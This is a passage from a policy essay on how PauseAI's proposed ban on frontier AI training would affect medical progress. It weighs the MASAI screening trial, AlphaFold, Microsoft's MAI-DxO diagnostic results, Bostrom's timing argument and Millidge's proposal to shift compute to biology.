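The training ban applies to future training, so Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and the much larger models now on sale could stay in use. The ban would not force a medical company to withdraw a product it had built on one of them. This is the strongest part of PauseAI's promise about existing AI, and it covers general models as well as narrow ones.

The company could have trouble keeping the product up to date. It could give the old model new treatment guidelines to read with each question, which requires no training, but it might not be allowed to fine-tune the model. PauseAI's compute test covers models that "have more than 10^25 FLOPs used for training", which could mean all the training a model has ever had. On that reading, a medical fine-tune of a frontier model would count as training a banned model, even if it took only a few hours on one chip, and so would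 a small correction to stop the model giving dangerous advice. PauseAI could easily fix this by counting only new compute, provided it also stopped developers from combining many small steps into a large advance.

The deployment rule threatens existing products more, because PauseAI does not say whether models already in use would have to pass the tests for dangerous capabilities. If they would, the most capable general models would be the most likely to fail. Governments could remove those models from company servers in a day, but they could not recall copies people had already downloaded. A hospital running an open model on its own computers might therefore keep using it in practice, while a hospital paying for access to a better model could lose that access.

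Customers can quickly lose access to existing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched both off for every customer, but kept its other models available. The government gave no detailed reason in its letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases of frontier models.

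Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to attempts to get around its safeguards, though it had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. If Anthropic is right, and PauseAI's deployment rule counts one successful way around the safeguards as a dangerous capability, few frontier models could pass.

The suspension was short. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic announced the end of the controls on 30 June and restored access worldwide. In return, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the company reportedly agreed to look for security risks, notify the government of malicious activity and work with it on future releases. The government had also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model to allow time for safety evaluations. These arrangements are closer to PauseAI's idea of approval before deployment than the original order was. The order was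 not the kind of pause PauseAI wants, because it restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training stronger ones.

### Maier's criticism

Andreas Maier, who works on AI for medical imaging at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, criticized PauseAI's article about the directive in *What Really Needs a Pause*, a blog post published under the name akmaier. He says the article treated the restriction as a victory for safety and a reason for more pausing, though PauseAI might describe its argument differently. Maier accepts that frontier models can be dangerous and supports testing them and controlling access to the most capable ones. He complains that PauseAI considered the danger of access but not "the danger of lost access" for groups such as hospitals, universities and people defending computer networks. He also objects to excluding people by nationality,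 a rule in the US government's order that PauseAI's proposal doesn't include.

His medical examples don't support the complaint very well. He cites AlphaFold and related systems, which have sped up research on proteins, and software that has reduced radiologists' workload in breast cancer screening. The directive didn't restrict these systems, and they don't depend on Fable or Mythos. PauseAI also says it would spare narrow systems like these, and AlphaFold 2 and ordinary image classifiers fall below its compute limit by a factor of thousands or more.

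Maier would have a stronger case if his medical examples were general models. A doctor who used Fable 5 to search the literature, or a laboratory that used it to write analysis software, lost that help in June 2026, though only for eighteen days. Under a pause, these users might keep the model they had but would go without its successors, possibly for decades. PauseAI's promise about narrow AI does not help them, and PauseAI would most need to weigh their losses against the danger.

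## Whether medical progress would continue without stronger general models

Most medical AI would stay legal under PauseAI's rules, but medicine might still advance more slowly. A hospital could keep its scan classifiers and buy better ones each year while its patients waited longer for a cure that a stronger general model would have helped find. The size of any delay depends on how much of AI's contribution to medicine comes from narrow systems, and how much of the rest needs models that nobody has trained yet.

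### Breast screening and protein shapes

The best evidence for narrow AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening. It tested almost exactly the kind of software that PauseAI uses as its standard example. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. According to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, developers had trained, validated and tested the software on just over 200,000 scans, a tiny dataset compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a language model.

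The final results appeared in January 2026. The main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds in women whose last scan seemed clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, and the upper end of the interval only just meets that standard. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduced these cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference, 82 cases against 93, could easily be chance.

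The other results are stronger. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Earlier analyses of the trial found that AI support led to the detection of 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, a large reduction in a specialty that is short of staff. The trial did not measure deaths, and some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them.

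None of this required a frontier model. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that a clinic can start using the software by adding it to its existing IT systems, and that many Swedish regions have begun doing so. For several years, much of the benefit of narrow medical AI could come from hospitals adopting finished products. A training ban would not prevent that, although PauseAI's separate deployment rule might delay it.

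AlphaFold's medical value is harder to measure because it helps patients only indirectly, through research. Working out a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years, whereas AlphaFold 2 often predicts it accurately within hours. Google DeepMind has published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Drug researchers use the predictions to look for molecules that will attach to a protein involved in a disease. Researchers at Insilico Medicine, for example, started from an AlphaFold prediction of CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. Within 30 days, they had found a molecule that binds to it, after making only seven compounds.

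That first molecule bound weakly and was a long way from being a medicine. Most drug candidates fail later, in tests on people, often for reasons that a protein's shape does not reveal. Nobody has shown that AlphaFold has reduced deaths from any disease, though it would be early to expect this, since developing a drug commonly takes more than ten years. AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow model can transform one step of medical research, but much weaker evidence about how fast the whole process can go.

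### Diagnosis with general models

The most striking recent result for general models comes from Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Microsoft published a study of it in *Science* on 22 October 2026, along with an announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO consists of instructions and software that make several copies of a large language model act as a panel of doctors, who question the patient, order tests and revise their diagnosis as results arrive.

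The researchers tested MAI-DxO and physicians on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

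All the cases were simulations, so the study can't show whether patients would do better. The comparison on the hard cases also favored the AI, because the physicians were generalists working alone, while such patients would usually see specialists or a team. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, and the gap there was still 33 points. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will get normal care and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO.

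For a pause, it matters how much of this performance came from the underlying model. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, relays figures that the news site TechCrunch took from the study. Microsoft tried models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On the hard cases, accuracy was as follows:

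| Underlying model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

Without MAI-DxO, switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5 added more than 32 points, while adding MAI-DxO to Gemini 2.5 Flash added about 22. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO. So most of the ability to diagnose came from general training, which supports the view that stronger general models make better medical tools. The pattern isn't fully consistent, since GPT-5.5 alone did worse on the hard cases than the older GPT-5.

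These figures also partly support PauseAI's claim. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 could stay in use during a pause, and MAI-DxO improved their performance without any training, so medical developers could presumably keep finding better ways to use a model whose parameters never change. It is unclear how much progress this would allow, and governments might decide that a pause on improvements in how models run covers systems like MAI-DxO.

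The medical effect of a pause depends heavily on when it starts. If governments had adopted PauseAI's proposal in October 2024, when the limit was GPT-4, OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5 without a guarantee of its safety. Doctors would have gone without a tool whose value nobody could have measured at the time. A pause starting now would have the same drawback, because most of the medical benefits it would prevent would come from things nobody has built yet.

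Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that the company is already working with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, to train a foundation model for healthcare, due in 2027. He expects health models to become about ten times more capable within two to three years, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. A healthcare model that read medical records and journals well might exceed PauseAI's MMLU ceiling, in which case the training ban would cover it.

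### Whether usefulness and danger can be separated

Some critics of a pause accept that it would spare narrow AI but say that narrow AI would not deliver most of what AI could do for health. They argue that medicine needs more than discovery, because someone also has to test a new treatment, manufacture it and get it to patients. More money for medical research in the 1920s would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners depend on industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale liquid helium production. On this view, a better protein model would speed up discovery but not the other stages.

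General agents, AI systems that can do many kinds of office and scientific work with little supervision, could in principle speed up every stage of developing a treatment. They could design experiments, write trial protocols, plan factories and deal with regulators. On this view, they would improve health far more than AlphaFold has. But PauseAI fears losing control of AI like this, which can pursue long projects across many fields. If the same abilities produce both the benefit and the danger, no definition of "narrow" can preserve the benefit while excluding the danger.

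This objection is serious, and MAI-DxO supports part of it, since a general model did the diagnosing. But a system that interviews patients and orders tests doesn't need to be able to run a company, break into computers or design its own successor. Developers now train these abilities and medical skill into the same model, by choice and perhaps also because of how learning works. Nobody knows how much medical skill a model would have if developers left out the dangerous abilities.

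The point about bottlenecks also weakens the case for general agents. MASAI's researchers enrolled their first women in April 2021 and published their final results in January 2026, partly because they had to follow every participant for two years. An AI could have sped up the paperwork, but it could not have shortened the follow-up period. Agents might run many more trials at once, or predict a treatment's effects so well that regulators accepted shorter trials. These advances would be enormously valuable, but they are speculative.

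### Counting the lives lost to delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most quantitative case against a long delay in his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might learn to cure. In his simplest example, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Someone who cared only about their expected lifespan should then accept a probability *p* of fatal catastrophe as long as:

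(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, or *p* < 97%

That number compares building superintelligence with never building it, whereas a pause only postpones the decision and may make the eventual attempt safer. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. By a rough application of Bostrom's reasoning, a one-year pause is therefore worthwhile if it lowers a 20% risk of catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points. A twenty-year pause, during which roughly 15% of people would die, would have to lower that risk by about 14 points, to 6%.

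Safety researchers might manage the first of these fairly easily. The second is a much stronger demand, and PauseAI's pause has no end date. Bostrom concludes that under many assumptions the best course is to reach advanced AI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. PauseAI's plan is nearly the opposite, since it would stop developers before they reached the dangerous stage.

Bostrom's calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. It counts only people alive today, which leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. Many supporters of a pause consider that the largest loss. Bostrom also assumes that superintelligence would bring radical life extension. A delay would do less harm if narrow AI could achieve more during the pause. If narrow tools cut the death rate by a tenth, they would remove about a tenth of the deaths he counts against waiting.

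Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, makes a shorter and less careful version of the argument for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Senator Bernie Sanders had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause. Londoño replies that a pause would stop medical breakthroughs, but he does not distinguish between narrow and general AI. His main example is a Stanford team that used AI to create new viruses that attack bacteria. These viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus, so they might one day help treat infections that antibiotics can't.

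The example fails as an objection to PauseAI. The Stanford researchers designed their viruses with the Evo family of DNA models, and even the largest of these, Evo 2, used less than a quarter of the training compute that PauseAI would allow. To show that PauseAI's version of a pause would have prevented a breakthrough, Londoño would need to cite one that depended on a frontier model.

### Moving money and computing power to biology

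The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in September 2026 that a pause could speed up medicine, at least for a while. He thinks the only deeply dangerous AI work is the small part aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better ones. Leading companies put huge resources into automated AI research and long coding tasks. If governments banned just that work, the companies could move their engineers, data budgets and chips to biology, materials science and mathematics. They would also still have a business, so they would have less reason to break the rules.

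Millidge adds that patients may not benefit much from an unrestricted race either, because a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself would want all the computing power it could buy and could outbid hospitals and laboratories for it. This is a useful correction to the assumption that, without a pause, the most powerful AI would go straight to work on cancer. But his point applies only while the race lasts, and he concedes that in the long run other fields would advance more slowly without self-improving AI.

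In his most optimistic claim, he guesses that spending a frontier model's whole compute and data budget on biology would produce a model 10 to 100 times more capable in biology than a general model trained with the same compute. His reason is that training in one field helps little in another. He offers no experiment in support and does not say how he would measure a hundredfold gain in capability.

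One way to arrive at such a number is to suppose that biology makes up between 1% and 10% of a general model's training. A specialised model would then get 10 to 100 times as much biological training. But ability rises much more slowly than compute. In language models, prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so a hundredfold increase reduces it by about a fifth:

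100^−0.05 ≈ 0.79

A modest fall in error can bring surprisingly large practical gains, so this doesn't refute the guess. But data may be a bigger obstacle than compute, so the part of the argument about money may be stronger. Companies that could no longer spend billions on larger general models could pay laboratories to run experiments that produce the data biology models lack.

PauseAI's rules would block the most ambitious version of this plan. Epoch AI estimates that matching a frontier training run would take about a hundred times Evo 2's compute, or 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 22 times PauseAI's limit. The limit would allow less than a fivefold increase over Evo 2's compute, which leaves some room to specialise, but far less than a frontier-sized run would.

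Millidge also considers it very unlikely that a biology model would spontaneously learn to improve AI, whereas PauseAI warns that powerful narrow models could develop abilities nobody intended. If Millidge is right, PauseAI could safely exempt biology models and give up much less medical progress, but otherwise his specialised models might need the same controls as general ones. Developers could test this by training larger biology models in stages and checking for abilities outside biology.

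He acknowledges that his alternative would be hard to enforce. Inspectors would need to monitor the data and training tasks in every large run, and companies could argue that AI research tasks also help a model learn biology. PauseAI's plain compute limit would be much easier to enforce and have fewer loopholes, but it would give up some medical progress.

### Accepting slower cures

Supporters of a pause disagree about how much it would set back medicine. In an essay on what she calls "Pause World", Elmore expects people to keep enjoying the advances of narrow AI. She suggests they might finally get the promised cancer treatments by "taking the time to do real trials". The MASAI trial fits that hope quite well, because careful testing, not a bigger model, gave Swedish clinics a reason to adopt the software. But MASAI tested cancer detection, not treatment, and Elmore gives no example of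 a cancer treatment that would arrive sooner in a pause. She also asks whether it is safe to use even narrow AI in decision making. A strict answer could lead to limits on tools that help doctors choose treatments.

PauseAI's *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments* replies more generally to people who expect great benefits from AI. It agrees that AI could be very beneficial but says it could also cause serious problems, and that more time would help people learn to develop it safely. For a healthy young person, a pause would mostly mean getting the benefits later, but someone with a fatal illness might not live to get them. The reply offers that person only whatever narrow and existing AI can do in the meantime.

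Emma Pierson, a computer scientist who works on AI in medicine, accepted in a June 2026 essay for *The Atlantic* that slowing AI could delay cures, but judged the delay justified. Her position requires that the danger from stronger general models be large, and that a pause reduce it enough to justify the deaths that faster progress might have prevented. It does not require narrow AI to keep pace with general AI, or a pause to move money into biology.
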